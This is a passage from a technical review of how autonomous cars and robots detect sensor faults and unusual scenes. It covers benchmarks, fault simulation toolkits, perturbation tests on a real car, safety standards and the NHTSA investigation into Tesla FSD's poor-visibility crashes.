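Comparing two sensors to detect faults fails when the same condition degrades both. Possenti and colleagues warn that systems which combine sensors often assume that faults are independent. Fog breaks that assumption for a camera and a lidar because it shortens the range of both. An object that neither detects causes no disagreement between them.

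### Unusual tracks

Fertig and colleagues monitor the tracks of nearby road users rather than the sensor data. They took the tracks from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 traffic scenes of 20 seconds each, using a lidar-based detector and two time steps per second.

The monitor learns with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an encoded version of missing data instead of the data themselves, so its encoder can ignore detail that is impossible to predict. During training, the program blanks out four time steps of a track. The encoder processes the remaining steps, and a small second network predicts the codes of the missing ones. The correct codes come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, like the one in AxonAD, which receives the complete track.

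In use, the encoder turns every time step into 32 numbers, and the monitor keeps the highest value of each number over the whole track. A standard outlier method then compares these 32 maximums with those of 18,253 training tracks. The team tried the local outlier factor, a Gaussian mixture (which describes normal data as several overlapping bell curves) and an angle-based method, which measures the angles between the directions from one point to all the others. These angles vary little for a point far from the rest.

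The team created artificial anomalies by copying the test tracks and adding about 5 m/s to the speed at a single time step, so half the test set was anomalous.

| Outlier method | Input | AUC-ROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | False positives when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | Original track | 0.594 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 70.3% |
| Gaussian mixture | Original track | 0.698 | 14.8% | 28.5% | 59.7% |
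| Angle-based | Encoded track | 0.877 | 23.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Local outlier factor | Encoded track | 0.861 | 27.1% | 53.9% | 62.6% |
| Gaussian mixture | Encoded track | 0.791 | 11.4% | 38.8% | 69.0% |

Encoding clearly improves AUC-ROC, though the Gaussian mixture did better on the original tracks at the strictest setting. Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor remains useful when few false alarms are allowed, but that depends on how common the errors are. If one track in 1,000 had such an error and the monitor caught 23.4% of them at a 1% false positive rate, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

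A simple rule that compares speed with distance travelled would probably also catch most of the test faults. An extra 5 m/s for half a second would carry a car 2.5 metres further, but the error model leaves the positions unchanged. The baselines did not include such a rule.

A track monitor also misses the worst lidar fault, a complete blockage, because the lidar then produces no tracks to score. The experiment left out road users tracked for fewer than eight time steps (four seconds), and a partly blocked sensor would produce many such short tracks.

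### A failing sensor or an unfamiliar scene

A strange track may come from a bad measurement or from a cyclist doing something absent from the training data. The same ambiguity affects methods that use images and scans.

*Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, 2022) combines lidar and camera data to find unknown objects, not sensor faults. The program groups the lidar points that stand on the road, and a lidar detector classifies the groups it can recognise. For each remaining group, the program cuts out the matching part of the camera image and gives it to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. If none of 16 ordinary classes reaches a probability of 0.25, the program reports an unknown object. It found a dumpster, but the team had no labels to calculate a score with. The lidar detector has no class for trees or poles,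 so the program relies on the camera image to recognise them. If mud on the lens hides a tree, CLIP may fail to recognise it, and the program will then report an unknown object instead of a dirty lens.

Most research on anomalies in camera and lidar data concerns the scene rather than the sensor. The 2022 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues explicitly excludes sensor anomalies, and the benchmarks also focus on the scene. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 earlier data sets for detecting anomalies on the road. In 19 of them the anomalies are unexpected objects, and in the other three they are events such as crashes. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, from 2025, adds high-resolution lidar, again to find unexpected objects on the road.

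AnoVox consists of scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Its 178 anomalous objects include 33 animals and 53 household items, and in some scenes the car ahead brakes suddenly. Its main contribution is a clear definition of normal, which covers the car and its sensors, the places and weather, and the other road users in the training data. Because this definition includes sensor placement, a camera knocked out of position would be an anomaly, but the test data contain no such case.

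The first two detectors that the team tried on AnoVox performed poorly. A camera method had an AUC-ROC of 0.573 and a lidar method had 0.433, while guessing would score 0.5. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, got much better results with eight detectors from industrial inspection. These use networks already trained on ordinary images to convert each small patch of a picture into features. PatchCore stores the features of normal patches and scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest one. PaDiM fits a bell curve to the normal features at each position in the image. Dinomaly trains a second network to rebuild the features and flags the places where the rebuilt features don't match the originals.

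| Detector | Feature network | AUC-ROC for whole images | Best F1 for whole images | AUC-PR for pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | WideResNet | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 333 ms |
| Dinomaly | DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 45 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly | DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 19 ms |
| PaDiM | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 45 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | DeiT-Small | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 32 ms |

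PatchCore almost always detects that an image contains a strange object but rarely locates it. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its stored patches, which don't record position. Even Dinomaly misses small or distant objects and makes mistakes on bends. The two papers' scores aren't comparable, because *AnoVox* divides the scene into half-metre cubes, and anomalies make up a much smaller share of these than of an image. The newer test is also small. It has 1,850 frames from ten scenes, about 270 of the frames contain an anomaly, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The F1 scores are calculated at the threshold that worked best on the test labels.

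Every anomaly in this test is an object on the road, seen by a simulated camera with a perfect lens. A score of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that a detector notices a cow or a television in the lane, but the test doesn't show whether it would notice mud on the camera.

### Simulating sensor faults

The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues could help fill this gap. It adds faults to finished images, lidar point clouds and radar scans from the Boreas data, at four levels of severity from mild to extreme. It records the fault, the affected part and the severity for every frame, so the labels are exact.

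Some of the programs use physical formulas. For fog, the toolkit multiplies the brightness of a lidar return from distance r by

exp(−2·σ·r)

and deletes all returns from beyond the visibility limit V = 3.912/σ, where σ describes how dense the fog is. With σ = 0.04 per metre, the limit is about 98 metres, and a return from 30 metres away keeps 9% of its brightness. For a radar in which a share f of the antenna elements has failed, the signal drops by −20·log₁₀(1 − f) decibels. If half the elements fail, that is 6 decibels, so a quarter of the power is left.

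Other programs simulate only a fault's symptoms. When the driver software crashes, a camera repeats its last good image and a lidar returns an empty scan. A timing fault delays images by up to eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Faults last for several frames in a row, and slow ones, such as an ageing laser, can grow from mild to extreme.

So far the team has used the toolkit only to illustrate faults, showing one from each category on a single frame per sensor, with further examples in a supplement. It has not tested any detector. For some lidar and radar pictures, it tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. Nobody has yet compared the severity levels with measurements from damaged sensors, so a fault labelled "severe" may be milder or worse than a real one. The team says that a detector trained on these faults needs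 to be checked on real degraded data.

Some of the faults are also too easy to detect. Two real camera images are never identical in every pixel because of sensor noise, so a program can detect a repeated frame by comparing it with the last one. The artificial lidar points are even easier to detect because the toolkit leaves their time and laser fields undefined so that users can identify them. A learned detector that reads those fields could find every added point without learning anything about faults, so anyone using the toolkit as a benchmark should remove the fields first.

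### Detecting a dirty lens or a blocked lidar

Dirt is a known fault, so engineers can collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. *VALISENS* (2025) does this for dirt, ice, fogging and permanent damage to the image sensor. It combines public driving data with recordings from reliability tests, and adds physically produced faults for the rarer classes. The car-parts supplier Valeo released WoodScape, which *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes as the first public data set of images from partly covered cameras. Labelling is difficult because one person may call a smear light and another may call it heavy. Confusing neighbouring grades may therefore matter little, but missing an opaque patch is serious.

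A detector trained on clean images is still useful for damage that nobody anticipated, but PatchCore would probably be a poor choice. Its memory contains many patches of asphalt, which a dark smear on the lens can resemble. PaDiM compares each patch with normal patches at the same position, so a smear that looks like asphalt should stand out where the image normally shows sky.

Motion is a stronger clue, because objects on the road move through the image and grow as the car drives, while dirt on the lens stays on the same pixels. A detector that added up each pixel's anomaly scores over a minute of driving would make the dirt stand out from passing objects. It would have to ignore the car's own bonnet and allow for the sky, which also changes little on a straight road.

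A blocked sector of a lidar stays at the same angle to the car. Missing returns alone are weak evidence of a blockage, because an open field also returns nothing, and wet asphalt and dark surfaces absorb much of the laser light. A blockage is far more likely if the radar or camera repeatedly detects vehicles in a sector where the lidar finds none. Checking the age of the last scan is also worth adding, since it takes almost no compute and catches a lidar that has stopped.

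A sensor-fault detector needs two kinds of test. Recordings with real dirt or blockages show how many faults it finds. Scenes with strange objects and clean sensors, which AnoVox already provides, show how often it mistakes an object, such as a cow, for a sensor fault.

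## Does an alarm tell the car that it is in danger?

An alarm means the current readings differ from those in the training data. The cause may be dangerous or harmless, and a car can be in danger while all its readings look ordinary.

### Four combinations

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual readings | On ice, the steering wheel turns but the car goes straight on | On a ferry, the satellite position moves while the wheels stand still |
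| Usual readings | Low sun hides a stopped car from the camera, so the car keeps the speed and steering of an empty road | The car drives steadily along a clear motorway |

An anomaly detector separates the rows of this table, but the car needs to know whether it is in danger, which is what the columns show. The metrics used to score detectors also concern only the rows, because the labels in the test data mark whether a fault or an odd condition is present, not whether anyone was at risk. In the simulated *PATH* data, for example, a detector earns the same credit for detecting an 18 km/h headwind as for detecting a loss of regenerative braking.

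Suppose a fleet records 100 trips with unusual readings, 10 of them dangerous, and another 30 dangerous trips with ordinary readings. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unusual trips has a precision, recall and F1 of 1 for detecting anomalies. As a warning of danger, it has a precision of 10/100 = 0.10, a recall of 10/40 = 0.25 and an F1 of 0.14. Better anomaly detection can't improve these figures, because the detector already finds every anomaly without a false alarm.

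### Which disturbances change how a car drives

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) fitted a Volkswagen Passat with 72 programs that distort camera images or lidar scans while the car drives itself, and measured how the distortions affect the car. They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and the other finds objects in lidar scans and plans a path around them.

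For each disturbance, the team first measured on recorded data how much the system's output changed. Then they let the car drive at 20 km/h along parts of a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They began with the strongest version of each disturbance and tried weaker ones if the car failed. The table shows ten of the disturbances. The steering error is the mean squared difference between the network's commands for the disturbed and clean images, averaged over all strengths. For lidar, the table gives the share of objects the system still detected, also averaged over all strengths.

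| Disturbance | Sensor | Effect on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | Camera | Steering error 2.66 | Failed at four of five strengths |
| Raindrops | Camera | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at the strongest |
| JPEG compression | Camera | Steering error 0.35 | Failed at the three strongest |
| High-pass filter | Camera | Steering error 0.10 | Collision at the strongest |
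| Random noise | Camera | Steering error 0.10 | Finished at the strongest |
| Randomly thinned scan | Lidar | 74% of objects detected | Finished at the strongest |
| Fog | Lidar | 77% of objects detected | Failed at all three strengths |
| Noise added to nearby objects | Lidar | 97% of objects detected | Failed at all three strengths |
| Parts of objects cut out | Lidar | 97% of objects detected | Finished at the strongest |
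| Impulse noise | Lidar | 96% of objects detected | Failed at all three strengths |

The effect on recorded data only weakly predicted the failure rate on the street, with a rank correlation of 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system. None of the five camera settings with the largest steering errors was among the five that failed most often on the street. For lidar, two of the five worst settings on recorded data were also among the five worst on the street.

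Lambertenghi and colleagues explain part of the mismatch. In the lidar runs that the car finished, the system detected on average at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres. But during the drives, vehicles sometimes vanished briefly from the detections. The path-planning software then had to keep changing its plan, which may be enough to cause a collision even if the average detection rate is high. Errors also accumulate on the road, because a wrong steering command changes the next image.

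An anomaly detector in a car has an even harder task than the team did, because the team knew what the system would have done with clean data and the detector has only the disturbed data. It might give a high score to an image covered in raindrops and a low score to slightly compressed images, although, of the two, only the compression was harmful in these tests.

The danger also depends on the driving software. The team retrained the camera network on disturbed images, then drove both versions three times in each of four real conditions: mud, raindrops, low sun and wet ground. The original network finished 1 of its 12 runs, and the retrained one finished all 12. A detector trained on clean images would raise the same alarm for mud on the windscreen whichever network was driving, because the mud is equally unusual, but only the car with the original network was in danger.

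The original network failed in all three runs with real raindrops, although it had completed the run with the strongest artificial ones. The two tests used different parts of the street, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives reason to doubt that artificial disturbances are as dangerous as real ones. The results come from one car, one street and one low speed, and the camera network is a small design based on one from 2016. The team apparently ran each artificial disturbance only once per strength, so some of the results may be due to chance.

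A much larger simulation gave similar results. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors into the information that the perception software passes to the driving software, without simulating the sensors. It simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with such errors. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delayed data and positions that drifted in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Positions that drifted in a straight line brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds.

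Missed objects are the hardest of these errors for an anomaly detector to catch. If the perception software fails to report a crossing car, the driving software gets the same input it would get at an empty intersection, so the input looks normal. Phantom objects may be easier to detect because they can appear suddenly or move in impossible ways.

### Do flagged scenes carry more risk?

Researchers can also run a detector over ordinary driving and check whether the scenes it flags are riskier than the rest. Crashes are too rare to use as the measure of risk, so they use substitutes such as time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed its speed.

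Le and colleagues applied their hand-written rules for risky or odd driving to 100 hours of recordings from European roads. The rules marked 550 events, about 2% of the data. Of the 100 events that their detector scored as most anomalous, 84 matched a rule, compared with 65 for a plain Isolation Forest and 12 for 100 randomly chosen events. Twelve is oddly high for rules that mark 2% of the data. The paper concludes that the detector finds 84% of the rule-based anomalies, but that figure is the precision of the top 100. The recall is 84/550, or 15%, and could not have exceeded 18% with a list of 100 events.

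The rules also use the same features as the detector. For instance, one rule marks an extremely large change in relative speed, and relative speed range is an input to the detector. Agreement between the two therefore shows only that the detector flags extreme values of its input features, not that it finds danger. Video of the highest-scoring events is better evidence. The team found real hazards in it, including sudden braking after another car changed lanes without signalling, but the paper doesn't report how many of the events were hazardous.

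Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, used measures of risk that are more independent of the detector. They studied the paths of human-driven vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of California freeway. A Transformer takes 2.5 seconds of movement from one vehicle and up to six neighbours and predicts the next 2.5 seconds. An Isolation Forest then uses the largest prediction error in each scene to flag the most unusual 15%.

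The anomaly score correlated weakly with the measures of risk. The strongest rank correlation was 0.31, with how sharply vehicles closed in on each other. The correlation with time to collision was −0.24, so more unusual scenes tended to have shorter times to collision. The correlation with the smallest gap between vehicles was −0.16.

The link between alarms and danger is clearer among the flagged scenes. Lyu and colleagues also flagged every scene with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The table of four combinations is based on their counts and a total of about 18,900 scenes, which is implied by the 15% setting.

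| | Time to collision below 1.5 s | Time to collision 1.5 s or more |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unusual | 1,932 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 1,575 | about 14,500 |

About 68% of the flagged scenes had a short time to collision, compared with 19% of all scenes, so an alarm does indicate higher risk. But the detector missed 45% of the scenes with a short time to collision. Closing in on the car ahead is common in dense traffic, so the model can predict much of it, and the detector doesn't flag what the model predicts well.

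Time to collision is a poor measure of danger. If nearly a fifth of ordinary five-second scenes fall below the limit, most of them must have ended without harm. Time to collision also misses some hazards. In one of the 388 scenes that only the Transformer method flagged, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked hard, although time to collision never fell below the limit. The team calls such scenes subtle risks, but some of them could be tracking errors. The data preparation removed only vehicles that jumped more than 10 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, so a 3-metre error would remain and produce a large residual.

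### Filtering alarms by meaning

If unusual readings are often harmless, a second step can try to judge what each one means. The most detailed tests of this idea used robots, not cars.

Rolland and colleagues added an image-and-text model to their robot monitor to dismiss alarms about harmless changes. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a correct run, and a map of the most suspicious areas. It then identifies the anomaly and classifies it as harmless or as a threat to the task, such as a spilled cup.

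The team first measured the effect of harmless anomalies on a soldering task. When these counted as normal, the share of normal images that the monitor correctly left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, the monitor caught 85.8% of the images showing failures but still raised a false alarm on 25.2% of the others. The filter also requires a lot of computation, and the team warns that frequent alarms would slow the system down, which would matter more in a moving car than at a workbench.

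In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trained two models instead of one to sort events for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. One model learns to predict the next frame in videos of successful readings, and the other learns to do so in videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. The robot classes a new video as a success if only the first model predicts it well, a known failure if only the second does, and an anomaly if neither does.

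The robot responds differently to each class. It waits for the next command after a success, returns later to a gauge it failed to read, and zooms in and tries again after an anomaly caused by a distant, blurry view. Ho and colleagues consider the known failures more dangerous than anomalies such as glare or shadow, because a known failure may lead the robot to report a wrong reading, while glare or shadow only prevents a reading.

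Their best usable score, the error in predicting a compressed version of the next frame, classified about 91% of each class correctly in a test on 135 videos. When the team raised the threshold from the 90th to the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, accuracy on anomalies fell to 77%, and at the highest calibration score it fell to zero.

The method also decided two to three and a half seconds before a human observer, on average, but the clips averaged only ten seconds, so this lead may not be early warning. Another score decided six to nine seconds before the observer, close to the start of the clip. It probably reacted to how the scene looked from the beginning, not to signs of a coming failure. On the robot, one classification took about three minutes because the models ran on an external computer and the network was slow.

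### What the car can do after an alarm

The right response depends on the cause, the speed and the surroundings.

| Response | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch sensors | A single sensor is degraded and a healthy one can replace it | The car switches away from the healthy sensor |
| Slow down | The car still detects the road but less reliably | Faster traffic comes up from behind |
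| Stop | The car can no longer drive safely | The car blocks a live lane |
| Call remote staff | The car has stopped or has time to wait | The connection fails or the operator has too little time |
| Only record | The anomaly looks harmless | The car continues into a hazard |

Stopping can be the most dangerous choice, even though it seems cautious. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether an alarm made the cars stop. The crashes still show that a false alarm could be deadly if it stops a car on a motorway.

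Every response takes time, and a late alarm leaves less of it. If a car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to detect a problem and start braking, and then slows at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a stopped vehicle is 100 metres ahead and the car can brake at 6 m/s². At 100 km/h, braking takes 64 metres. The car covers the remaining 36 metres in 1.3 seconds, and the combined response time of the detector, the software and the brakes must fit within that. At 60 km/h, braking takes only 23 metres and leaves 4.6 seconds. The tunnel robot's smoke detector from the earlier example, which would need about 4.5 seconds, would be far too late at 100 km/h and barely in time at 60 km/h.

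Slowing down at a weak alarm gives the car time to check whether the alarm is real. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, provided the traffic behind can adjust. A detector with a high false alarm rate could safely trigger this response in light traffic, but it couldn't safely trigger an emergency stop.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Most detection studies do not examine what happens after an alarm. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built a system that connects alarms to responses and tried two of its monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3. The system monitors the object-recognition software, not the car's own signals.

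The Function Monitor compares the objects found by several recognition models, one using the camera and another the lidar. It checks only a zone around the car, calculated from speed, steering angle, braking distance and the car's dimensions, so disagreement about a distant tree causes no alarm. If the models disagree by more than a set limit about the type, distance or size of an object in the zone, the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers derive these limits from an analysis of hazards, which ties the alarm to danger more closely than a threshold taken from healthy data does.

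The Anomaly Monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to detect camera scenes unlike those the recognition models were trained on. When it flags a scene, the system is meant to switch to a simpler program that finds objects by their shape in the lidar data and needs no training. The full design can also exclude a recognition model whose output differs from the majority, slow the car, make an emergency stop, record the event, or alert a remote operator. The operator can change the driving mode, stop the car, drive it remotely or send someone to it.

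The test had two staged scenes in a car park. In the first, the team put a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model found no vehicle, so the Function Monitor flagged the scene and the car made an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the scene because the training data contained no pedestrians in that position, and the car stopped again.

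The team then retrained the recognition model on the recorded scene and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the Anomaly Monitor raised no flag and triggered no emergency stop. The danger was the same, since a person was still lying in the car's path, but there was no alarm because the scene had become familiar. The ordinary driving software now had to avoid the person, so silencing the monitor this way is safe only if that software brakes reliably for people on the ground.

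These demonstrations show that a monitor can trigger the brakes on a real car. Aslam and colleagues describe them as qualitative and give no rates of missed hazards or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and haven't validated the automatic switch to the simpler program. With only two models, the Function Monitor can't take the majority vote that the design calls for, so it can detect a disagreement but not resolve it. The second run used the same kind of scene as the retraining, so it doesn't show that the model would recognise a person lying on a dark road in the rain.

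### What standards and regulations require

An anomaly score contains none of the three quantities that engineers use to rate a hazard under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions: how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the safety measures have to be.

The standard also sets a deadline, the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to when a hazard could arise if nothing intervened. Detection and response together must fit within it. In the example of the car at 100 km/h, a fault that hides the stopped vehicle when it is 100 metres away would leave 1.3 seconds. For the most demanding class of hazard, ISO 26262 also sets a target that safety mechanisms or the design itself deal with 99% of relevant hardware failures, weighted by failure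 rate. A detector's recall on test data is a different quantity, but the target suggests that a detector with 50% or 60% recall would fall far short of such a requirement on its own.

ISO 26262 leaves the safe state to the manufacturer's hazard analysis, and for some faults a controlled stop may be enough. Aslam and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the standard requires highly automated cars to keep operating after a component fails. Their stronger criticism is that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume engineers can specify what a system should do, although nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like.

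ISO 21448 is the standard for equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, much like the four combinations at the start of this section. Manufacturers have to show that the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, is acceptably low. An anomaly detector can help them find unknown scenarios in fleet recordings, but someone still has to decide which ones are hazardous.

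UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The case has to cover faults and degraded sensors, and the developer has to check it against data from vehicles in use. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular detector. A high AUC-PR would be weak evidence in a safety case unless the developer could also show which faults the detector misses and what happens to the car when it misses them.

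UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. The system has to check itself continuously for failures and detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors. It can respond by slowing down or by asking the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it may start at once after a severe failure. At 100 km/h the car covers 278 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to detect most problems long before they become urgent. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to ask, and requires them to respond to failures by bringing themselves to a condition of minimal risk.

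These rules leave the choice of method open. An unsupervised detector could be one part of the required self-checks.

### Cars that failed to notice their own poor vision

The clearest official case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

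The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust or mist, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency also found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

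Both failures fit the earlier analysis. If the camera system doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, the car drives as it would on an empty road, so its speed and steering look ordinary. A warning that comes a moment before impact would still count as a success on a benchmark that requires only one flag anywhere in the anomaly. NHTSA's new investigation is examining whether the system can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond."

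Tesla began updating the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The agency thinks the crash count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search. It is examining six more recent incidents.

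An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but the agency hasn't yet concluded that the software is defective. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would be about September 2027. The agency's documents don't indicate whether Tesla's software learns from unlabelled data, so the case is evidence about detecting degraded sensors in general, not about any particular method.

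The investigation also covers how the warning reaches the driver. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing Electrek, reports that in 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, even if the software had detected the glare in time.
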